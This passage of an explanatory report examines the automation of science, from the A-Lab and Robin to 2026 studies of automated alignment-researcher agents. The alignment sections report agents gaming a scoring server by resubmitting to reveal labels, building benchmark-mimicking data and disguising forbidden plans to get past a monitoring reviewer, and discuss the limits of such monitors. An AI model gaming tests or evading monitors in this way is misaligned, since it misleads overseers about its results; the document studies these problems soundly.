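The A-Lab also had a limited choice of actions. Slow reactions were a problem for 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. Chemists commonly deal with this by regrinding the sample and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the program that chose new recipes did not have these options. When Szymanski and colleagues reground some samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

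### Were the materials new?

The original paper called the compounds "novel". *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 reported products, including two that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was a new material.

Part of the problem was how software reads X-ray patterns. A powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. To check whether a compound is present, the software calculates the pattern the compound should produce and adjusts the details of its structure to minimise

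Σ wᵢ × (yᵢ − cᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ is a weight that reflects the precision of the measurement. This procedure, Rietveld refinement, can produce a good fit for the wrong compound. A less symmetrical structure has more details to adjust, so it may fit better even if it is wrong. Leeman and colleagues argued that automated refinement was not yet reliable, and that many of the A-Lab's patterns fitted known compounds better.

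The other problem was disorder. Table salt is a regular arrangement of sodium and chlorine. If potassium replaces some of the sodium at random, the result is a disordered mixture, and chemists don't usually regard every such mixture as a new material. In an ordered compound, sodium and potassium would each have their own positions. The databases that supplied the A-Lab's targets contain only ordered structures, because the calculations behind them can't handle a position that is half sodium and half potassium. A database may therefore list an ordered compound as unknown even though chemists have already made the disordered version.

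Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were known compounds with disordered structures, mistaken for new, ordered ones. An X-ray pattern can sometimes distinguish the two, because an ordered structure may produce extra peaks. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so if the elements that are mixed in the disordered structure have similar numbers of electrons, the two patterns may be almost the same. Leeman and colleagues also criticised looking only for evidence that the target was present. A chemist claiming a new material should first check whether known ones could explain the pattern.

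In 2026 Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand and found that the A-Lab had been right in 36 of the remaining 40 cases, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis after the original paper appeared.

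The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. The two groups still disagree about how often the A-Lab identified its products correctly, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. It also argues that the X-ray pattern for each of the 36 can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. On that basis, the A-Lab may have made most of its target materials without discovering a new one.

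The quality of the X-ray analysis matters more in a closed loop than in a laboratory where people check each result. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software judged that more than half of the product was the right compound, so a false positive would have added a wrong entry to the results and ended the search for a recipe that worked.

### Language models in the laboratory

Adam's builders had to write out yeast metabolism as logic before the robot could propose anything. Language models can get much of their background knowledge from published papers, so they can work on subjects that nobody has formalised. Some can also operate equipment. King mentions Coscientist, a 2023 system that searched the internet and equipment manuals, wrote code, and used it to run chemistry experiments.

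Two more recent systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, have proposed biological hypotheses that experiments support. In both cases people did the laboratory work.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin and first described it in 2025. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then proposed a test and a list of drugs. Researchers ran the test on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more drugs. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity to find out how such drugs worked, and its analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

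Robin performed a more varied set of tasks than Adam, and its output included a possible explanation as well as a list of active compounds. But people chose the disease and supplied the cells, the practical details of the experiments and the expert instructions that made the data analysis reliable. The developers said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, although scientists had already studied related drugs in the same type of cell. Clearing debris in a dish is only a proxy for preserving sight, so Robin's result is roughly equivalent to a confirmed hit from a drug screen.

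Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. In one test, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how the same pieces of DNA had reached so many species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to get into a cell. The group's experiments, which they had not yet published, had already shown that the pieces could use tails from many different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after about two days.

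Because the experiments came first, nobody could have adjusted them to suit the machine's suggestion. The test is weaker evidence of original thought, because the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that the pieces steal tails from viruses, and gave Co-Scientist a page of background along with the question. The remaining step was important but fairly short. The researchers had also noticed for themselves that the wide spread of these pieces was puzzling.

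*AutoResearch AI* places Co-Scientist at the level where AI does substantial work but people verify it. It finds that current systems are much better at searching, drafting and coding than at validating results or rejecting weak ideas. It predicts more autonomy in fields where machines can run experiments and check the results quickly. That would favour agents that run experiments on AI models over those that need a biology laboratory.

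### Is integration the remaining problem?

King argued in August 2026 that machines can already do the individual components of science, and that "the problem is integration". The systems above partly support this claim, because each lacks something another has. Robin can read papers but has no robots, while Adam had robots but relied on a database with missing entries. If Adam had been able to search the literature, it might have found the six links that people already knew about, and the evidence against its hypothesis about BCY1.

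Better integration might also have helped the A-Lab. Chemists already understood disorder, and the A-Lab's designers could have connected the lab to a program that tested disordered alternatives. These failures happened because the machines lacked concepts that people already had, and they provide no evidence about whether a machine could have invented those concepts itself.

King claims that machines can do all the components of science, but he is much less confident about their ability to invent concepts. He writes that it "remains unresolved" how a machine could change the language in which it represents a problem and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. If inventing concepts is one of these components, his claim is too strong. Most of the components he lists involve generating hypotheses, deducing their consequences, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the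 results, all of which a system could do with a fixed set of concepts.

King's 0-to-5 scale of autonomy makes the same distinction. At level 3, a system runs a closed loop within a question and a set of experiments that people have defined. Adam, Eve and the A-Lab all seem to belong there. At level 5, it can identify important problems and create new concepts and methods. King says that reaching the higher levels will take more than longer chains of automated tasks, because a system would have to change how it represents a problem and recognise when an instrument is inadequate. So integration may be the main obstacle to better closed loops, but by King's account a machine that could do science without people would need these other abilities too.

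Concept formation may emerge once the other parts work together. A system that could read widely and run its own experiments would find far more results that its model could not explain, and it might respond by adding a variable, as BACON.4 did on a small scale when it introduced conductance. But it would first have to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, which is another problem on King's list. When a yeast strain grows unexpectedly well, the gene may do something else, the plate may be contaminated, or the model may leave out a whole kind of process. Adam could reduce the effect of a bad well by repeating the measurement, but its builders had to consult the literature to learn that its model was missing regulation.

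## What AI does in alignment research in 2026

Adam's yeast growth experiments took up to five days. Training and testing a small language model can take half an hour, and an AI agent can do it without incubators or robot arms. This makes it convenient to build a closed loop for empirical alignment research, and researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme published two attempts in 2026.

Language models had already taken over much of the work of carrying out alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, if a person describes the experiment and supervises. Even before coding agents became popular in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used language models to help interpret other models' inner workings, monitor their reasoning and spot attempted misuse. In the two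 Anthropic studies, agents also chose what to try next. The researchers call these agents automated alignment researchers, meaning that they propose, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a system that is more capable than its supervisors, a problem people may face with future AI. A small language model, the teacher, stood in for the people, and a larger one, the student, stood in for the future system. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The student had to learn this from examples that the teacher had labelled, with many mistakes.

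The score is called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

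Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that scored its answers. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow made the results worse because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested an idea's main assumption.

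One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's first guess, relying more on the student where the teacher is unreliable. The student trains on the combined labels, and the process repeats. Another method, which scored 0.75, discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst with the student's internal representations. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", though they could still understand it.

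The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 does not cleanly measure how much better the agents are at research, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours, compared with about 110 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. And the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test.

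Some of them exploited this. An agent could change its answer to a single test example, submit again and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

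They did this themselves, with mixed results. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the best human-tuned one. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial didn't test the method that reached 0.97. They suspect they extracted the student's first guesses poorly, since they asked only for a one-letter answer. That may be right, but they also found that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

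Transfer matters more here than in most machine-learning research. The agents reached 0.97 because a server compared their answers with correct labels. The experiment stands in for a situation where people supervise a system on questions they can't answer, so nobody has those labels. Researchers would have to develop a method on questions with known answers, and it would be useful only if they could then rely on it when the answers are unknown.

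### Ten alignment failures

The second study covers more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which benchmarks already existed. They included deception, reward hacking, power seeking, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure the researchers picked a small open model that had plenty of room to improve. The agents then worked like this:

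1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper, before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
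4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result, and the agent began again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

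A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to a score of 1. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring a benchmark.

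Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios, talks to the model and rates its worst behaviour. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

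These checks are much stronger than April's, but they are narrower than the names of the failures suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For instance, they treat lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie as separate mechanisms, and the deception benchmarks test only the first. For some failures, the hidden benchmark was another part of a visible one. The results are good evidence that agents can fix a behaviour that people have already specified, but a model that improved on "deception" could still deceive people in other ways.

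The fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The study rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on a test of general ability, and a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points would usually pass. No single drop was statistically clear, but if scores were as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because some of the ten used the same original model. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

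Chen and colleagues moderated several claims when they revised the paper, though the main results did not change. They dropped "reliably" from the original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and limited its claim to well-characterized failures. The conclusion now says the methods *largely* preserved general abilities, and the abstract now describes the human researchers' methods as "one-shot". The first version said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. The revised version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers.

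### The 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to write down an idea for fixing one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

The researchers implemented and scored the people's ideas, though, and the people never saw the results or had a chance to correct their ideas. The agents could revise their methods after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. As in drug screening, more candidates mean a higher best score. If both groups' ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations.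 Some of the agents' advantage must have come from learning as they went, but the study doesn't show how much. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%, well above the human average. Both used the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. Researchers had already published versions of this idea.

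In another test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents working on a fixed set of benchmarks don't need an expert to tell them where to start. But all the agents began by reading a survey of human research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique, so the test doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary.

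### Cheating and the monitor

Chen and colleagues used a monitor to read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported.

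The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, which counts only the cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases. The cases were easy to confirm because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues' study of reward hacking suggests that developers could lose this advantage if they trained future agents against the monitor.

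### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also asked whether a weaker AI could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

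This result is more impressive than April's failed attempt at production scale, but the evidence is weaker than for the small models. The agent used Petri's scores to choose between its attempts, and the 65% is also a Petri score, so there was no independent test. The released model's training also had to cover much more than these ten failures, which makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's claim that the agent's solution was about 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure.

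### What people supplied

In both studies, people made the decisions that gave the scores their meaning:

| | April: weak teacher | August: ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Training a student from a weaker teacher's labels | Ten behaviours, each with a written definition |
| Metric | Performance gap recovered | Share of the safety gap closed on three to five benchmarks |
| Rules | No access to the correct labels | No benchmark data, no copying from stronger models, no clear loss of general ability |
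| What the agents chose | Methods and experiments | Training methods and data |

Choosing a metric took a lot of judgement. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the labels were right and that the responses showed the behaviour in question rather than a misunderstanding of the test. This is like checking, in the enzyme experiment, that a low reading meant the drug had blocked the enzyme.

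Wen and colleagues say that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic admits it chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. But new or rare failures may have no benchmark for agents to improve on, so the researchers also suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. This would automate part of evaluation design. Even with a good test, some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and an agent could then make far fewer attempts to fix them than it can with half-hour training runs.

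### Research without a score

It is much less clear how well agents do without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

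Two cases are a very small sample, and people who have done a project themselves may be unusually demanding judges of someone else's version. Still, the same model beat the human proposals in August. One plausible explanation is that an agent can use a benchmark score to see when it has gone wrong, but has to notice its own mistakes when working on an open-ended question.

No comparable trial seems to exist for conceptual alignment research. The nearest examples are Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures a related ability, and Anthropic's auditing agents, which automate a small part of the work. Transformer describes these agents as trying to design evaluations and investigate new models, with many limitations. Neither example shows an AI producing a new threat model or safety case that experts then accept.

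Part of the difficulty is deciding how to judge such work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes giving agents the notes and code from a completed project and comparing how well they continue it with how well people do. It also proposes having non-experts use agents to solve problems that researchers solved only after the model's training data ended. These tests would be useful, but they need past projects whose results people trust. Conceptual research has relatively few of those, because experts often still disagree about which work was right.

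### Three forecasts

Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be the easier part to automate. He thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine everything inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

He then expects the automated experiments to help with conceptual work. For example, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out what kind of AI assistance helps people spot them. They could also leave recent events out of a model's training data and check its forecasts against what happened. Researchers could use whichever methods worked best to evaluate conceptual research by AI, and so come to trust more of it.

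This plan depends on whether methods that work on checkable questions also work on the others. A technique for finding planted mistakes may miss a mistake that everyone shares, including the people who do the planting. Carlsmith recognises that tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, but hopes that lessons from more checkable fields will generalise.

Carlsmith also allows that the order could be reversed. Conceptual work might be easier to automate, because an AI can get feedback on an argument without waiting for an experiment. In 2025 he already found AI systems decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates. But fast feedback helps only if it is accurate, and his main worry about conceptual research is that people's judgements of it are unreliable.

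David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work more finely. He names five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a task: how cheaply people can verify the output, how well they have specified the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. These lead to four categories:

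| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6–12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Progress, but slower and less even |
| C. Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice the productivity with AI help, but no big change within 18 months |
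| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

The August study fits the forecast for category A. Its agents also did some category B work, since they adapted known techniques and chose their own experiments. Africa's forecasts for C and D run until September 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

Africa also tentatively estimated that well-defined mathematical work might lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months. One reason was that the best models scored about 50% on both the easier levels of the FrontierMath benchmark and a hard programming benchmark. He concluded that well-defined mathematics was about as difficult for AI as open-ended engineering. The argument was rough, because similar percentages on different tests needn't mean similar difficulty. The proofs of open problems later in 2026 suggest that any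 lag was short.

His other reason will probably hold for longer. Before proving anything, theorists have to turn a messy concern into an abstract problem, and it is hard to check whether they have left out something important. That step belongs to category C. So even if an AI were excellent at proofs, progress in theoretical alignment research could still depend on someone stating the right theorem.

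Africa acknowledges that progress could come suddenly. Better ways of checking alignment claims would make formalisation more like ordinary technical work. AI might also be able to replace research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, with reasoning and a large search. The 30 runs that did no better with a human starting idea are weak evidence for this, but only for choosing a method after someone else has chosen the problem and the metric.

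*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical and conceptual research from the direct work of making a particular AI system more aligned, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated first, largely because it needs the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, which developers are automating anyway. In November he predicted that agents would soon be able to find training methods that raise a score on an alignment benchmark. The August study had already shown that agents could do this for small models.

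His most important choice is to group the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual work. He accepts that researchers currently do this design work alongside their experiments, and that it is often the hardest part. But he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research before it can design good metrics. If the metrics are poor, developers might even get worse results by optimising them than by following their best guess about how to train a safe system.

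Carlsmith wants automated experiments to make people better at evaluating conceptual research, but somebody would first have to decide what those experiments should measure. If Cotton-Barratt is right, that decision is conceptual work, and people may have to keep making it long after agents can run the experiments.

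## Why some parts came first, and whether the reasons hold for alignment

In the alignment studies of 2026, people decided what the machines should measure, as they had in most earlier sciences. The table lists 13 of the main historical cases by date.

| Work | Kind of work | Date | What people supplied | How people checked the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations for weapons physicists (ENIAC) | Formal work | 1945 | Equations and starting conditions | Working sample cases by hand |
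| Measuring substances in blood (AutoAnalyzer) | Execution | 1956 | Protocol, reagents, the quantity to measure | Solutions of known concentration |
| Proving known theorems (Logic Theorist) | Formal work | 1956 | Axioms and the theorems to prove | Following each proof line by line |
| Identifying molecules (DENDRAL) | Formal work applied to data | From 1965 | Rules of chemistry | Comparing predicted masses with measured ones |
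| Inventing mathematical ideas (AM) | Concept formation (disputed) | 1976 | About 115 concepts and 250 rules of thumb | Lenat's own judgement |
| Finding laws in tables (BACON) | Pattern-finding | Late 1970s | The variables and clean data | Seeing whether the formula fitted |
| Reading DNA | Execution | 1986 | DNA samples and the chemistry | DNA of known sequence |
| Screening drug candidates | Execution | Late 1980s | Target, assay, library, hit threshold | Repeat tests and counter-screens |
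| Linking genetic variants to traits | Pattern-finding | 2000s | The trait, the variants, a statistical model | A strict statistical threshold |
| Matching yeast genes to enzymes (Adam) | Closed loop | 2009 | A model of yeast and the form of every hypothesis | Repeated growth tests, the literature, a few purified proteins |
| Predicting protein shapes (AlphaFold 2) | Pattern-finding | 2020 | About 140,000 known structures and a score | Structures nobody had yet published |
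| Making inorganic powders (A-Lab) | Closed loop | 2023 | Target compounds and published recipes | Software that read X-ray patterns, later people |
| Proving open theorems (language models) | Formal work | 2026 | Usually the problem | Expert readers or Lean |

Formal work appears at both ends of the table, so the order isn't simply experiment first and theory last. Five features might better explain why some work was automated early: it was repetitive, people could specify it completely, they could check the output with little effort, they had large datasets they trusted, or someone would pay for a lot of it. A forecast for alignment research depends on which of these features still matter when a language model does the work.

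### Repetitive work

Much of the work in the table was tedious. Technicians measured glucose all day, and human computers repeated the same few arithmetic operations. But the Logic Theorist, AM and BACON did not relieve anyone of a tedious job.

Some very repetitive work also stayed with people for a long time, because they had a reason to automate it but didn't yet know how. Physicists had machines that could measure a bubble-chamber track well before they had any that could reliably find an interesting one. Crystallographers tried one mixture after another to make a protein crystallise, and robots took that over only around 2000, four decades after computers started doing the calculations.

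Some parts of research were automated first for economic reasons. A device that costs $50,000 to build and saves $5 of labour on each test pays for itself after 10,000 tests, so nobody would build one for an experiment that a scientist does twice. If a researcher can instead spend $100 worth of time writing instructions for a language model, and the saving per test is the same, that time pays for itself after 20 tests.

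Alignment research has plenty of repetitive work, such as the 1,601 attempts in the August study of ten alignment failures. But agents can also write the code for a one-off experiment. Repetition is therefore probably a weaker guide to what AI will take over than it was for earlier machines.

### Work that people could specify

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A driver, for example, can't fully explain how to drive. Until recently, programmers had to explain a task in full to get a machine to do it.

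In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used this idea to explain how computers had changed work in the United States. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Their first example is Jacquard's loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. They count driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, however often people do them.

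Autor, Levy and Murnane compared descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. They also argued that cheaper routine work makes nonroutine work more valuable, as when better searches of old cases improve a lawyer's research. Their data covered the whole economy rather than science in particular, but if the same thing happens in alignment research, cheaper experiments will raise the demand for people who can design good ones.

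This explanation fits the table better than repetition does. Logicians had already written down the axioms that the Logic Theorist used, and chemists could state many of DENDRAL's rules, but Hough could not list the operations by which a person spots an interesting event in a photograph. Autor and colleagues also cite Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility, which helps explain the laboratory machines. The AutoAnalyzer's designers had samples flow through a tube in a continuous stream, so the machine did not have to cope with spills and odd-sized test tubes.

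This explanation risks being circular. If "routine" means that a machine can do the task by following rules, then it is true by definition that rule-following machines do routine tasks. The explanation has to identify the difficult tasks in advance, and the economists did name some, including driving in cities and reading handwriting. Machines can now do both, although nobody managed to write down all the rules. Engineers trained the systems on examples, using the kind of pattern-recognition software that the 2003 paper mentions in a footnote as having had little influence at the time.

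AlphaFold is the clearest scientific case. Its designers could not have written rules for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but they could define a good prediction exactly, as one that places atoms close to their measured positions. People no longer have to specify how to do a task, but for this kind of training they still have to specify what counts as success.

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that limit the automation of science: subjective goals, missing or unreliable inputs, searches that would take too much computing, and hardware that is hard to build. A goal is subjective when, for example, scientists choose between two models partly by taste. The paper found that automation had mostly been confined to tasks with clear objectives and well-defined parts.

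Some alignment research fits that description. A researcher can ask an agent to close the gap on four benchmarks without reducing general ability by more than a set amount. Defining a good threat model or safety case is much harder. Even "deception", which had a written definition in the August study, covered more kinds of behaviour than the benchmarks tested.

### Outputs that were cheap to check

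Some goals are easy to state but expensive to check. For example, "find a compound that cures this infection" is a fairly clear goal, but finding out whether a compound cures the infection takes a clinical trial.

Most of the machines in the table produced something people could check with much less work than it would have taken to produce it themselves. Formal work is an extreme case. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97. A reader can also follow a short proof without knowing how to find one. This ease of checking explains why proof was automated early better than any general feature of theoretical work does.

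Easy checks, where they existed, often tested something narrower than what scientists wanted to know. A statistical test could establish that variants in FTO were associated with weight, but researchers needed another eight years to find a plausible mechanism. Repeat tests could confirm only that a compound blocked an enzyme in an assay well. In both cases, machines did most of the work until the easy check stopped helping, and people did most of the rest.

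*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks in a similar way. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can define precisely what a bus looks like. The difficult tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

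Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more of these tasks than research on making AI more capable. A developer who wants a model to write better code can usually measure whether it does. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will act against people's intentions once it is in use, and can't safely release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, and models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the model that will be put into use.

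The post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research. But it accepts that safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, and that alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs.

So alignment research does have easy checks, but they apply to proxies, as in drug discovery. These checks should allow agents to take over a lot of empirical work. Deciding which proxies to use will remain harder to delegate, at least if people want reasons to trust those decisions.

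### Large, trusted data sets

The availability of data explains when particular kinds of pattern-finding became possible, but not the whole order. AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank, and genetic searches needed machines that could read the genome. However, the Logic Theorist needed no data, and the AutoAnalyzer needed only a few cups of standard solution.

The data had to be usable as well as plentiful. Musslick and colleagues give the example of materials science, where shared databases of stable compounds allowed machine learning to propose more than 2.2 million new ones. They also warn that AI literature reviews will mislead people if the papers are fraudulent or nobody can repeat their results.

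Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so if a developer wants an AI to do alignment research as well as the best people, someone has to decide who those people are.

Data about how models behave is easy to collect. Determining a protein structure again costs about $100,000, while a researcher can collect thousands of conversations with a model in an afternoon. However, alignment research is short of trusted answers, especially in conceptual work.

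Researchers may be able to get around this partly by borrowing answers from other fields. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. The expert supplies the right answer, and researchers test whether the non-expert can reach it with some form of AI help. Carlsmith proposes a similar test in which physicists from other specialties try to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of a model that hasn't seen them. Such experiments would provide evidence about methods of supervision, but they would not create an archive of correct answers about alignment.

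### Someone to pay for volume

Demand explains how widely a machine spread better than it explains when somebody first built one. Hospitals wanted thousands of glucose tests, the US Army wanted the trajectories of artillery shells, and drug companies wanted to test every compound they owned. There was no comparable demand when Lenat wrote a program that produced mathematical concepts and Langley wrote one that rediscovered laws of planetary motion.

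Musslick and colleagues note that custom laboratory equipment often costs millions of dollars and seldom suits another field. Drug discovery was already heavily automated, for example, but materials scientists could adapt relatively little from it. By contrast, an agent that a company has trained to write software can run alignment experiments the next day, so alignment researchers can benefit from automation that others have paid for.

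Carlsmith extends this argument to evaluation. Companies would like AI to design products, plan business strategy and find treatments for cancer, and they will need ways to tell whether it has done these things well. Some of their methods should also work for alignment research. But he cautions that AI companies may concentrate on automating their own capabilities research and solve the evaluation problems of sciences like biology too late to help alignment research. He adds that mistakes do less harm in other fields. A developer can try again if a training run fails, but might not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

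The market is also a poor guide to how much conceptual alignment research people need. A drug company may want a million assays, but a few correct threat models would be far more useful than a million threat models, and producing more of them doesn't help identify which are correct.

### Testing "specified and checkable" against the cases

Of the five features, specification and easy checking explain the most about the order of automation, provided that "specification" means specifying what counts as success. Together they explain the order better than the rule that experiment comes before theory. ENIAC, the Logic Theorist and DENDRAL, three of the first four rows, are exceptions to that rule, but all three are unsurprising if machines first take over work that people can specify and check.

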